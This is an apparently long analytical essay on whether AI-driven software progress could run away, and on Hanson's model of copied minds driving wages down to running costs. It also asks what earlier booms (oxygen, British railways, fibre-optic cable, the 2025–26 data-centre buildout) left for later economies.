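
| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

The research organisation Epoch AI has cited an estimate of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same value applied to AI research, progress could become at most about six times as fast as it is now. The equal weights are also an assumption. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour would quadruple the pace if computing power had a weight of a quarter, but raise it by only a third if it had a weight of three-quarters.

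Forethought's note argues that studies of manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research. The studies typically cover changes in the ratio of labour to capital of about a factor of two, whereas a software runaway would change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster, which could help them choose better experiments and stop bad ones early. These are good reasons to distrust the 0.7 figure, but they don't provide a better estimate.

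The note's most direct reply is that researchers need experiments, and better software lets them run each one with less computing power. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that efficiency doesn't make these more numerous because the largest models become more powerful too. The note responds that such experiments have become much scarcer over the past ten years without slowing progress. This is some evidence against a hard limit, but AI companies were also hiring rapidly and buying far more computing power in that period, which could have hidden a partial limit.

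The note concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would have little effect early in a runaway but could stop it later. The note estimates a 10–40% chance of gaining at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so a company that can easily replace researchers with computing should have shifted strongly towards computing. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that computing is not a bottleneck. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments researchers need, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.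 An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Neither result deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. They based this on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and his colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed, both results could be badly wrong.

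Training is another possible bottleneck. Some algorithms work much better than older ones on large models but hardly any better on small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is computing power for training and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T stays fixed, improving A helps only until it equals T, and then capability stops rising. They add that researchers may have found this kind of algorithm because they expected to have more computing power each year. If the supply stopped growing, researchers might look for different ones.

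### Weak links

Research could also slow down because AI can't do some part of it. If AI takes over every task except one, the remaining task sets the pace, as the slowest station does on an assembly line. Economists call this a Baumol effect or a weak-link problem. It also restrains growth in models of the whole economy, such as Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's. Tadepalli applies the same mathematics to AI research.

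In his model, the greatest possible speed-up from AI is

speed-up = (1 / human share)^(1 / (1 − σ))

where the human share is the fraction of tasks that AI can't do, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks instantly. If no task can make up for another (σ = 0), people can concentrate on the remaining tenth and research goes ten times as fast. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's main assumption, the limit is about 370 times.

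The limit rises as AI learns to do more tasks, so a runaway continues only if the human share of the research work shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli estimates how fast it shrinks using data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR measures the length of the tasks that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This length has been doubling every four to seven months, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work still left to people.

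After removing the part of this trend that comes from more computing power, he puts the returns from AI's growing range of tasks at 3.45, compared with the 1.07 given above for efficiency. A software intelligence explosion needs both to exceed one, and both do in 49% of his simulations. He warns that the 49% isn't a probability. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so the true chance is probably lower if his other assumptions are right.

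Runaway self-improvement can also stop after it has started because one part of the software doesn't improve. Cunningham and his colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of the software but not another. Suppose two steps in training use equal amounts of computing power. If one step no longer needed any, overall efficiency would only double, and the other step would account for all the remaining use. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. In these cases the runaway ends without using up any physical input.

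Progress in AI research might not carry over to the rest of the economy either. AI could become extremely good at tasks with easily checked answers, such as making code run faster, while other work hardly changes. Physical work is an obvious candidate for the weak link that holds back growth. In an example from *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025), computers can take over mental work after about 12 years but physical work only after 92. Bara assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much computing power as mental work, and that the supply grows by only 22% a year. If the supply kept growing 3.3-fold a year, computers could take over physical work after about 15 years. A weak link may therefore delay growth for much less time than such examples suggest, at least where more computing power is enough to remove it.

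### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham and his colleagues have tried to work out whether AI is already improving itself fast enough to keep accelerating. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained per unit of software progress > 1

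They set the returns to research at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third quantity is about 6.5 index points per 2.7-fold increase in efficiency. The condition therefore holds if each extra index point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and his colleagues compare Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with its Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% per point. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to meet the condition. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration but that the feedback is getting stronger.

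The 9% average is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and the staff were answering about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. But the rate could also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the average over those points would be 19%, above the threshold.

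The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and his colleagues list estimates of yearly software progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year while research inputs triple, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the 9% would already exceed it. At 2.5-fold a year, the threshold is about 18%. The conclusion that AI hasn't crossed the threshold therefore depends on which estimate of software progress is right.

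AI companies report that their models are doing much more of the work. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In an April 2026 comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than Anthropic's staff 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures are all self-reported, and none measures how much faster AI is improving.

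In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervise the work. Even if AI did that 26% instantly and without help, Tadepalli's formula gives a maximum speed-up of 35% if no task can make up for another, or 2.2 times with his preferred elasticity. The rapid rise is more striking than the current share, because a few more months at that pace would leave people with much less of the work.

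In an October 2026 paper, Tadepalli finds that the rate of software progress matters more than any other input in his model. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. Cunningham and his colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much computing power they use to train their models and how they divide their research budgets. With those figures, outsiders could check whether the feedback had crossed the threshold without relying on what staff say about their own productivity.

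## Copied minds and the fall of wages to running costs

A program that can do a person's job can transform the economy without getting any better, as long as it is cheap to copy. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson worked through what would happen if the program were a *copied mind*, or *em*, which is a software emulation of a particular human brain. Engineers would scan the brain, record each small unit and its connections, and run a model of the whole on a computer. They could do this without knowing how the brain thinks, much as a programmer can move software to a new type of machine without understanding everything the software does. The em would have the skills and habits of the person they scanned.

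Ems wouldn't need to grow up or go to college, so the supply of labour could grow as fast as factories made computers. Hanson concludes that total wealth would rise while wages fell, until a copy earned little more than it cost to run. In later work he suggests that this era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it.

### The lawyer who agrees to be copied

Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether copies of herself exist. When someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she expects its life to be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. A lender could even buy the copy's computer and take repayments from its wages.

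The same offer is open to every copy, so copying continues until wages reach the lowest level that any capable emulated lawyer will accept. A few willing lawyers could supply the whole market, so wages would fall this far even if most people refused to be copied on those terms. Many of the original lawyers would lose their jobs even though the number of lawyers had risen.

Copying could stop when nobody suitable was willing to work for lower wages, or when copies could no longer pay for their own upkeep. Hanson expects upkeep to be the actual limit, because lenders would look for capable people who value life even when it is hard, and copies of those people would soon outnumber everyone else. He doesn't expect copies to become as poor as possible, though, because a lineage that copied itself recklessly would run out of money. The most successful lineages would keep whatever leisure made them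 more productive.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time a thousand people had been scanned and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds were available. Most ems (emulated human minds) would be short-lived copies that ended after one task. He adds that poor ems needn't be hungry or in pain, since comfort in virtual reality is cheap.

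A post on Econlib (2016) criticizes the book for not reasoning rigorously from its premise. Hanson himself puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand, according to Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. But the prediction about wages has firmer support than the rest. Another Econlib post points out that Malthus's model has failed for biological humans for centuries, yet accepts that it would apply to minds people could copy like software. Human incomes rose because the economy grew faster than the population, but the population of ems could grow faster than the economy.

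### Wages and rents when a resource is fixed

A standard formula for output shows where wages would stop:

Y = A × N^a × R^(1−a)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, N is the number of workers, and R is a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land. The number a lies between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output:

w = a × Y / N = a × A × (R / N)^(1−a)

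As N rises, each worker has less of the resource to work with, so the wage w falls. If a copy costs c a year to run, making another one is profitable only while w is greater than c. Copying therefore stops when the population reaches

N* = R × (a × A / c)^(1/(1−a))

Workers as a group receive a fraction a of output, however many there are, and the owners of R collect the remaining 1 − a as rent. Once wages have fallen to the running cost c, copies spend everything they earn on staying in operation, so the rent is the only surplus.

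Suppose a is 0.7 and wages start at 1,000 times running costs. Wages are then inversely proportional to the 0.3 power of the population, so the population can grow by a factor of 1,000^(1/0.3), or 10^10, which is 33 doublings, before copying stops paying. The last column of the table assumes that creating a copy costs as much as running it for a year.

| Wage, as a multiple of running cost | Population, compared with the start | Doublings so far | Output, compared with the start | Time for a new copy to repay its cost |
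|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 hours |
| 100 | 2,150 | 11 | 215 | 4 days |
| 10 | 4.6 million | 22 | 46,000 | 6 weeks |
| 2 | 1 billion | 30 | 2 million | 1 year |
| 1.1 | 7 billion | 33 | 8 million | 10 years |
| 1 | 10 billion | 33 | 10 million | never |

Population growth would slow well before wages fell to running costs. At first a copy would pay for itself within hours, and only the capacity of computer factories would limit growth. After 30 doublings, a copy would take a year to pay for itself, so investors who could double their money in a year elsewhere would already have stopped funding copies. The last few doublings could easily take longer than all the earlier ones together.

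Energy would probably run out first. Hanson's 1994 design for a tiny em body uses 16 watts and works 260 times as fast as a person, or about 0.06 watts per human-speed worker. Even at that rate, multiplying a workforce of three or four billion by 10^10 would take around ten times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. As energy became scarce, its price would rise and push running costs up until they met wages, at roughly twice the original c. Trammell and Korinek allow for a similar ending in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, where growth looks explosive for some time until land or energy limits it.

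Better technology wouldn't raise wages for long. If a is 0.7, doubling A raises the number of copies, N*, tenfold. Wages would then return to the running cost, c, while the owners of R would collect ten times as much rent. Halving c would also raise N* tenfold, but each copy would earn half as much.

The formula's main weakness is that it holds R fixed. Ems also use factories and power stations, and if those multiplied as fast as the ems did, wages wouldn't have to fall. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the same point about AI that can do all human work, arguing that more labour lowers wages unless capital or technology keeps pace. It calls a fall plausible because AI could multiply faster than traditional physical capital. That seems right for a while, since the supply of AI chips has recently doubled about every seven months and robot factories might take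 a year or more to double. But ems couldn't multiply faster than factories for long, because factories have to make their computers.

The formula also fixes labour's share of income at a, whereas *The Age of Em* predicts that this share will rise. That could happen if extra labour easily made up for scarce resources. If it didn't, labour's share would shrink and wages would fall faster than in the table.

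### Wages tied to the price of computers

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, reaches low wages by a different route, which doesn't need a fixed resource. While computers are too expensive to replace people, they do other jobs and make human work more valuable, so wages rise. Once a computer can replace a worker at a competitive price, nobody will pay the worker more than it costs to rent the computer:

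wage = P × (i + d)

The yearly rent on a computer has to cover the interest on its purchase price and its loss in value. If computer prices halve every two years, they fall at a rate of about 35% a year. At an interest rate of 15%, a $100,000 computer rents for $50,000 a year. When the same computer costs $1,000, the rent, and so the wage of a copied mind running on it, is $500 a year. That is enough to keep the machine running but too little for a person to live on.

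In this model, wages can rise for generations and then collapse, so the long history of machines raising wages doesn't show that they always will.

In Hanson's numerical example, the economy doubles every 16 years at first, and every 18 months with machine workers. The number of machine workers doubles faster still, about every ten months, so income per machine falls even though output is rising by 45% a year.

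People might still prefer human service in some jobs, perhaps for status. If those jobs kept a 5% share of output, the economy would double every 27 months, and human wages would rise along with it. Human wages therefore depend heavily on whether any such jobs survive.

The growth rates are much less reliable than the direction of change. Hanson calls his assumptions conservative, but raising the shares of labour, capital and computers by a fifth cuts the doubling time to less than six months. In a variant where technology improves with experience, lowering the share of human labour from 25% to 24.1% cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 24%, growth keeps accelerating and never settles at a steady rate.

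The same paper mentions a projection that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. This hasn't happened, but Hanson gave 2025 as a median with large uncertainties, so it is only mild evidence against his method.

### Three growth modes

Hanson's prediction that the economy could double within weeks comes mainly from history. A *growth mode* is a long period in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady exponential rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a sequence of them to estimates of world output over two million years. These are the results from his revision of May 2000:

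| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The date for industry looks strange because this version models the Industrial Revolution as a very gradual change, in which the new mode overtakes the old one only in 2020. In an alternative version, industry has a doubling time of 15 years and overtakes the old mode in 1903.

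Farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Hanson also compares foraging with the earlier growth of animal brains. If the next jump in growth rate is like one of these three, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In a later revision of the paper, from December 2000, Hanson describes the next doubling time as measured in days.

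*Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum, puts the economy's new doubling time at a week to a month. But the essay also has the economy doubling every 15 years and then speeding up 60- to 250-fold, which works out to three weeks to three months. A week to a month roughly fits the 6.3-year doubling time instead.

Hanson explains the jumps by the size of the economy. Many industries grow quickly for a time, but nearly all slow down because they depend on the rest of the economy. Very rarely, a fast-growing sector changes the rest enough for everything to grow at its pace. This may be possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, in which case each growth mode creates the conditions for the next.

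### A year or two, then something else

The earlier growth modes each lasted about seven to ten doublings. If the em economy doubled every month and lasted for a similar number of doublings or somewhat more, it would be over in a year or two. A typical em would run about a thousand times as fast as a person, so it could experience one or two thousand years in that time. Hanson says in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that something else may follow, but he doesn't know what.

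In the argument for a short runaway, the fast phase uses up its inputs and leaves behind equipment for a more ordinary economy. A growth mode in Hanson's account can instead end when a faster one replaces it. Farming gave way to industry while there was still plenty of land to farm, and the industrial economy grew faster. The em era could likewise end if ems build something that grows faster than they do.

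Hanson has guessed at what that might involve. In *If Uploads Come First*, the era ends when AI reaches human level at a competitive price, or when people understand minds well enough to merge copies or split off parts of them. His blog post *A Post-Em-Era Hint* notes that each era produced new ways to calculate and communicate, which the next era needed. Foragers developed reasoning and language, farmers mathematics and writing, and industrial societies computers and digital networks. Ems might invent a language for brain states or better markets for pooling their beliefs. He calls this a weak inference from three data points.

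A series of faster modes couldn't continue forever. Twenty-four monthly doublings would multiply output by 17 million, but energy use could double only 13 times before it took all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Output per joule would have to rise about two-thousandfold to make up the difference. Hanson thinks that growth would very probably reach fundamental limits within a few decades of the next transition. So his account still ends in a plateau, though possibly after several runaways.

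### How much the growth modes can show

Three modes provide only two jumps in world output, or three if brain size counts, and the result depends on how Hanson combines them. His alternative version fits the data nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%, but puts the next doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years. The estimate of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks therefore looks precise only because of the formula chosen.

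Roodman's preferred version has also predicted growth less accurately than the alternative. When he fitted both to data up to 1900, the preferred version predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, and the alternative predicted 35-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. For 2000 to 2019, the preferred version implies growth of about 5% a year, enough to double output in 13 years, but the doubling took 19 years (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*).

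Roodman fits a single accelerating process with random shocks, so his model needs no separate modes. In his preferred estimate, the growth rate rises with the 0.55 power of output, so each doubling takes about a third less time than the one before. His median forecast is that output becomes infinite in 2047. He accepts that this is physically impossible, and that his model doesn't explain well why income per person in leading economies has grown steadily for two centuries. But he also finds it odd that Hanson's model implies all the growth modes were already present among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, with the faster ones too small to notice.

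Better statistical methods may not settle this. A commenter in the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* concedes that, with data this poor, elaborate mathematics is not clearly more useful than informal argument. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* concludes that it is unclear how much weight forecasts should give the trends.

Growth has sped up enormously before, so the lack of a modern precedent isn't enough reason to dismiss a further jump. But that history gives little reason to prefer an estimate of weeks to one of months or years. *The Age of Em* also bases its estimate on how quickly today's factories could duplicate their own mass. Binder's more detailed calculation for robot factories gave about a year with existing methods, rather than a few weeks.

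### Stopping or taxing the copies

Hanson argues that if governments forbade copying without a strong international agreement, some country would still allow it, and that people might copy themselves secretly even under a world government. In the 2008 essay, he predicts a large black market unless enforcement is draconian. *The Age of Em* accepts that strong global coordination could prevent low wages, but says such coordination would need surveillance that is hard to manage.

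This seems to overstate what secret copying could do. By the formula above, illegal copies that added 1% to the workforce would lower wages by only 0.3%. A tenfold fall in wages would take more than 2,000 times as much labour, and the data centres and power stations for that would be very hard to hide. A ban could therefore miss many illegal copies and still protect wages. A country that openly allows copying is a much bigger problem, because its economy could quickly outgrow the others. A ban would therefore have to cover every country able to make enough computers.

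Hanson would rather tax copies and give the money to the people who lose out. In the example with a at 0.7, a yearly tax on each copy of nine times its running cost would stop copying when wages fell to ten times that cost. Output would be 46,000 times its starting level, compared with 10 million times without the tax. Rent and tax revenue would total 43,000 times the original output, compared with 3 million times from rent alone without the tax. The tax would therefore eliminate nearly 99% of the possible surplus, but it would still leave a very large amount that a government could share with people who own no land or other resources.

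### Whether people would keep their property

Without such a tax, human incomes would depend on what people owned. Hanson argues that most people could become richer if they held shares in land, companies and loans to ems. *The Age of Em* predicts that humans' share of wealth would fall while their total wealth rose fast. Someone with only a salary would lose almost everything, so Hanson advises people to diversify beforehand, perhaps by selling part of their future wages.

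Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017) reach a more pessimistic result with a model of robots in which only capitalists and skilled workers save. In their model, automation raises both growth and inequality. Wages eventually recover, but this can take generations, far longer than Hanson's em era would last.

Ems might also refuse to respect human property. Hanson answers that societies contain many groups that could seize power if they coordinated, yet short people, for example, don't conspire to kill tall ones. He recommends letting ems live, trade and borrow through the same institutions as humans, and warns against enslaving them or taxing them especially heavily. The warning about taxes limits how far his own tax proposal could go.

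Hanson's comparison to short and tall people is only partly reassuring, because they work together and need one another, while humans in this scenario would contribute almost nothing except their property. Ems would also experience centuries in a few of our months, which would give them time to change the law. They might still respect human property if they relied on the same rules among themselves, but Hanson doesn't show that they would.

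### Copied brains or ordinary AI

Nobody has emulated a human brain. In the 2008 essay, Hanson expected scanning and computer hardware to be ready within a few decades, but thought that good models of every type of neuron part might take longer. In 2024, researchers published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many. An emulation would also need to model how each cell responds to its inputs, which a wiring diagram doesn't fully specify.

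*The Age of Em* assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. In a talk about the book, Hanson based this on AI researchers' estimates that their fields had covered 5–10% of the distance in 20 years, which would put human-level AI two to four centuries away. The assumption now looks very doubtful because AI systems already do so much research work. According to *If Uploads Come First*, human-level AI ends the em era, so the era might never begin.

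The argument about wages applies to any machine that can replace a worker, and *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* treats ems and other such machines in the same way. Wages would fall more suddenly with ems, because ems would be close substitutes for people at nearly every job as soon as they became cheap. AI may take over some jobs long before others, and human work could keep its value in the jobs that remain.

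Even a gradual takeover of jobs by machines could be quick. In one of Hanson's examples, jobs are ranked by people's productivity advantage over computers, and that advantage is three times as great at the 75th percentile as at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines go from doing a quarter of all types of job to three-quarters in four years.

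An em, a worker with a person's memories and desires, would live on what it earned, whereas payment for an ordinary AI system's work would go to the owner of its computer. In either case, once competition had driven pay down to running costs, the surplus would go to the owners of land, energy and anything else that remained scarce.

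## What a finished boom leaves to the economy after it

The argument for a short runaway concludes that what the replicators built outlasts the fast phase and that a later economy rests on it. The arithmetic of doubling can't support either claim, and the cases so far point both ways. Nanofactories would still work after their owners cut off the feedstock, whereas machines that had eaten the biosphere would leave sludge. Nobody has seen a runaway of machines end, so most of the evidence has to come from older booms, few of which involved anything that copies itself.

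A boom can leave durable equipment, such as track or cable, along with ownership claims and technical standards that determine who may use the equipment and what will connect to it. It can leave knowledge and designs, which may outlast the machines people learned them from. It can change the environment, as the reindeer on St Matthew Island changed which lichens grew there. It also depletes some inputs, so later builders have to work around the shortage.

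What a boom leaves behind is a useful base for later growth only if it outlasts the boom and people other than its builders can use it. Even then, we can credit the boom only if nobody would have built the same thing as soon without it. This last condition is the hardest to check because it requires guessing what would have happened otherwise.

### Oxygen from photosynthetic microbes

Cyanobacteria are the clearest and oldest case of replicators leaving something valuable behind. These microbes use sunlight to split water, build themselves from the hydrogen and from carbon dioxide, and release the oxygen as waste. Before they evolved, the atmosphere held almost no free oxygen. *The rise of oxygen in Earth's early ocean and atmosphere* (Lyons, Reinhard and Planavsky, 2014) dates the initial increase to about 2.5 billion years ago.

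Animals and most other complex life came to depend on this waste oxygen. A cell gets roughly fifteen times as much usable energy from sugar by burning it with oxygen as by fermenting it. Oxygen meets all three conditions easily, since it has lasted, any organism can breathe it, and no other process on Earth makes it in comparable amounts.

But the rise of oxygen is poor evidence about short runaways, because it was slow and depends on a process that is still going on. The fastest cyanobacteria double in a couple of hours, yet oxygen approached its modern level only about two billion years after it first rose, because volcanic gases, dissolved iron and other things kept absorbing it. Oxygen has lasted only because plants and microbes keep making it. If they stopped, the weathering of rocks would use up most of it within millions of years. Later life therefore inherited a supply that living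 replicators have to maintain, rather than a stock of finished machines.

Oxygen also poisoned many microbes that had evolved without it, and their surviving relatives live in places it doesn't reach, such as deep mud and animals' guts. Oxygen helped remove dissolved iron from the oceans too. The iron settled as sediment, and those deposits are now the main source of iron ore, so the iron lost from the oceans eventually became easier for people to use.

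### The railway mania of the 1840s

People who think booms leave something useful usually cite the British railway mania. It was a boom in investment rather than self-replication, and it was limited by how much traffic there was to pay for more track. Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, dates it to 1844–49 and estimates that its cost, relative to the size of the economy, was equivalent to $4–5 trillion in the United States when he wrote. Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of new line, and companies had built about half of that by the early 1850s. In 1847 there were about twice as many railway construction workers as soldiers in the British Army.

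The totals below follow from figures per mile given by Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*.

| | 1845 | 1850 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles in service | 2,536 | 6,621 | 4,085 |
| Cost of construction | £89 million | £233 million | £144 million |
| Revenue per year | £8.8 million | £13.8 million | £5.0 million |

The extra track brought in about £1,200 a mile, whereas promoters had promised £2,000. This revenue was 3.4% of what the track had cost, and the companies still had to pay for coal, wages and repairs out of it. Railway shares lost 64% of their value between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Fraud was common, but Odlyzko argues that shares fell mainly because the new lines cost more and earned less than their promoters had forecast.

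The track remained after investors lost their money, and later companies added to it instead of starting again. *The Railway Mania of the 1860s* gives the network's length as 10,433 miles in 1860 and 15,537 in 1870. The normal distance between the rails has also lasted. Parliament set it at 4 feet 8½ inches for new passenger lines in Great Britain in 1846.

An investment that loses money for its backers can therefore still benefit the economy later. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. The rest went to others, mostly consumers. If railways were at all similar, Britain could have gained a great deal from lines that ruined their shareholders.

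The mania may have given Britain its railways only about four years sooner. Between 1855 and 1860, when investors were calmer, companies added about 420 miles a year. If they had built at that pace from 1844, they would have reached the 1851 mileage in 1855. This comparison is crude because the later companies already had a network to extend.

### Fibre-optic cable around 2000

American telecoms companies made a similar mistake about demand in the late 1990s. Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil* reports that industry officials claimed the internet was doubling every 90 days, or growing about 17-fold a year. It was actually doubling about once a year. So many companies were digging trenches in Washington, D.C., that the mayor imposed a moratorium.

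When the customers didn't come, prices collapsed. A fast link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002, a fall of 89% in two years. Several companies that owned such networks went bankrupt. Other companies then expanded cheaply by leasing the spare lines. One industry researcher told Gerena that buyers could get assets from bankrupt firms for "one cent on the dollar".

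Analysts disagreed about how much fibre was idle. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that ten of the largest American networks had about 40 strands in service in 2000 and 570 unused, or "dark". A study of 22 routes found that carriers were using about 150 of the 690 strands on an average route, or 22% (Channel Futures, 2001). The investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated that less than 3% of the country's fibre capacity was in use, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Debate rages over fiber glut*.

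The last two estimates are closer than they look because a strand carries many signals at once on different wavelengths of light. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* mentions an analyst's claim that carriers were using only 10% of the available wavelengths on working strands. If they used 22% of strands and 10% of the wavelengths on each, they would be using about 2% of capacity.

Some of this spare capacity was sensible. Trenches and rights of way cost far more than the fiber, so a company that is already digging saves money by laying extra strands, and it can put off buying the expensive electronics until it needs them. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* concludes that there were too many swaps and leases between companies, not too many networks. These swaps and leases made several companies appear to own the same route.

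Buried cable lasts for decades and anyone can lease it, so it meets two of the conditions well. The third is doubtful, as with railways, because carriers would have had to start laying cable within a few years even without the boom. If traffic kept doubling every year, carriers using 22% of their capacity would fill the rest in a little over two years, and carriers using 3% would take about five. Better electronics also made many strands unnecessary. By 2002 a single strand could carry more than the whole world's network could in 1994.

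The surplus was also of little use to many people, because companies had overbuilt the long-distance routes while connections to homes and small businesses were still scarce. Fast access in rural areas could cost 10 to 20 times as much as in cities.

### Installation and deployment

*Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), by Carlota Perez, who studies the economics of technological change, presents a general theory of how a boom becomes a base for later growth. It describes five technological revolutions since 1771, each lasting about half a century. In her account, each begins with an *installation period*, when investors pour money into a new technology and its infrastructure until a financial bubble forms and bursts. In the *deployment period* that follows, ordinary businesses use the infrastructure and the benefits spread through the economy. For railways, she places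 the crash in the late 1840s and deployment in the decades after.

If she is right, a crash can be useful because it cuts the price of the infrastructure, so new users don't have to cover the original cost. This happened with fibre. But she doesn't think deployment follows automatically, because it also needs new regulation and institutions, which a boom doesn't supply.

Critics doubt that history is so regular. Rosenberg and Frischtak (1984), in *Technological Innovation and Long Waves*, argued that earlier theories of this type had to explain why the waves come when they do, as well as find a pattern in the dates. British railways fit Perez's pattern only loosely. Odlyzko points out that investors in the mania of the 1830s eventually earned more than they would have from government bonds. Another mania came in the 1860s, well into what should have been the deployment period, and the network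 grew by almost half in that decade. Perez has since described the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as parts of one "double bubble". That may be correct, but a theory with five cases and such flexible dates is very hard to test.

Historians also disagree about whether a bubble is a good way to build infrastructure. William Quinn told Harford that much of Europe planned its railways centrally, while Britain's bubble left the country with an inefficient network that still causes problems. Mark Casson, an economist, tried to measure the waste by designing an alternative network for Britain in 1914. He argued that 13,000 miles of track could have done the work of the actual 20,000, at about three-quarters of the construction cost. The saving would have been about 15% of a year's national output.

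Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, accepts Casson's design but doubts that planners in the 1840s would have designed anything like it. Nearly everyone then believed that railways should run as straight as possible between big cities, bypassing the towns in between, and Prime Minister Robert Peel was enthusiastic about such lines. They turned out to be expensive mistakes because most traffic was local. John Hawkshaw, a leading engineer, thought in 1852 that government planners would have built even more of these direct lines.

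This seems a fair reply about the 1840s. It also shows a weakness in the idea that a later economy builds on what a boom leaves. People who build quickly commit to a layout before they know what the technology is for, and their successors inherit that layout along with the track.

### The data-centre boom of 2025 and 2026

Technology companies are now building data centres for AI on a scale comparable to the railway mania. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year.

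Investment in data centres that grows 84% a year doubles about every fourteen months, which is close to the estimates for robot factories. But this isn't self-replication, because data centres don't build data centres, and much of the money comes from advertising, online shopping and other businesses. At that rate, spending would match the output of the United States, about $30 trillion a year, in roughly six years, so growth will have to slow before then.

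Money is already getting tighter for some of the companies. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026). The article also cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, which would leave the companies' combined cash flow at about minus $163 billion.

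But customers do want the computing power. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and Microsoft's finance chief says demand still exceeds supply. Microsoft lowered its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion only because suppliers delivered capacity late.

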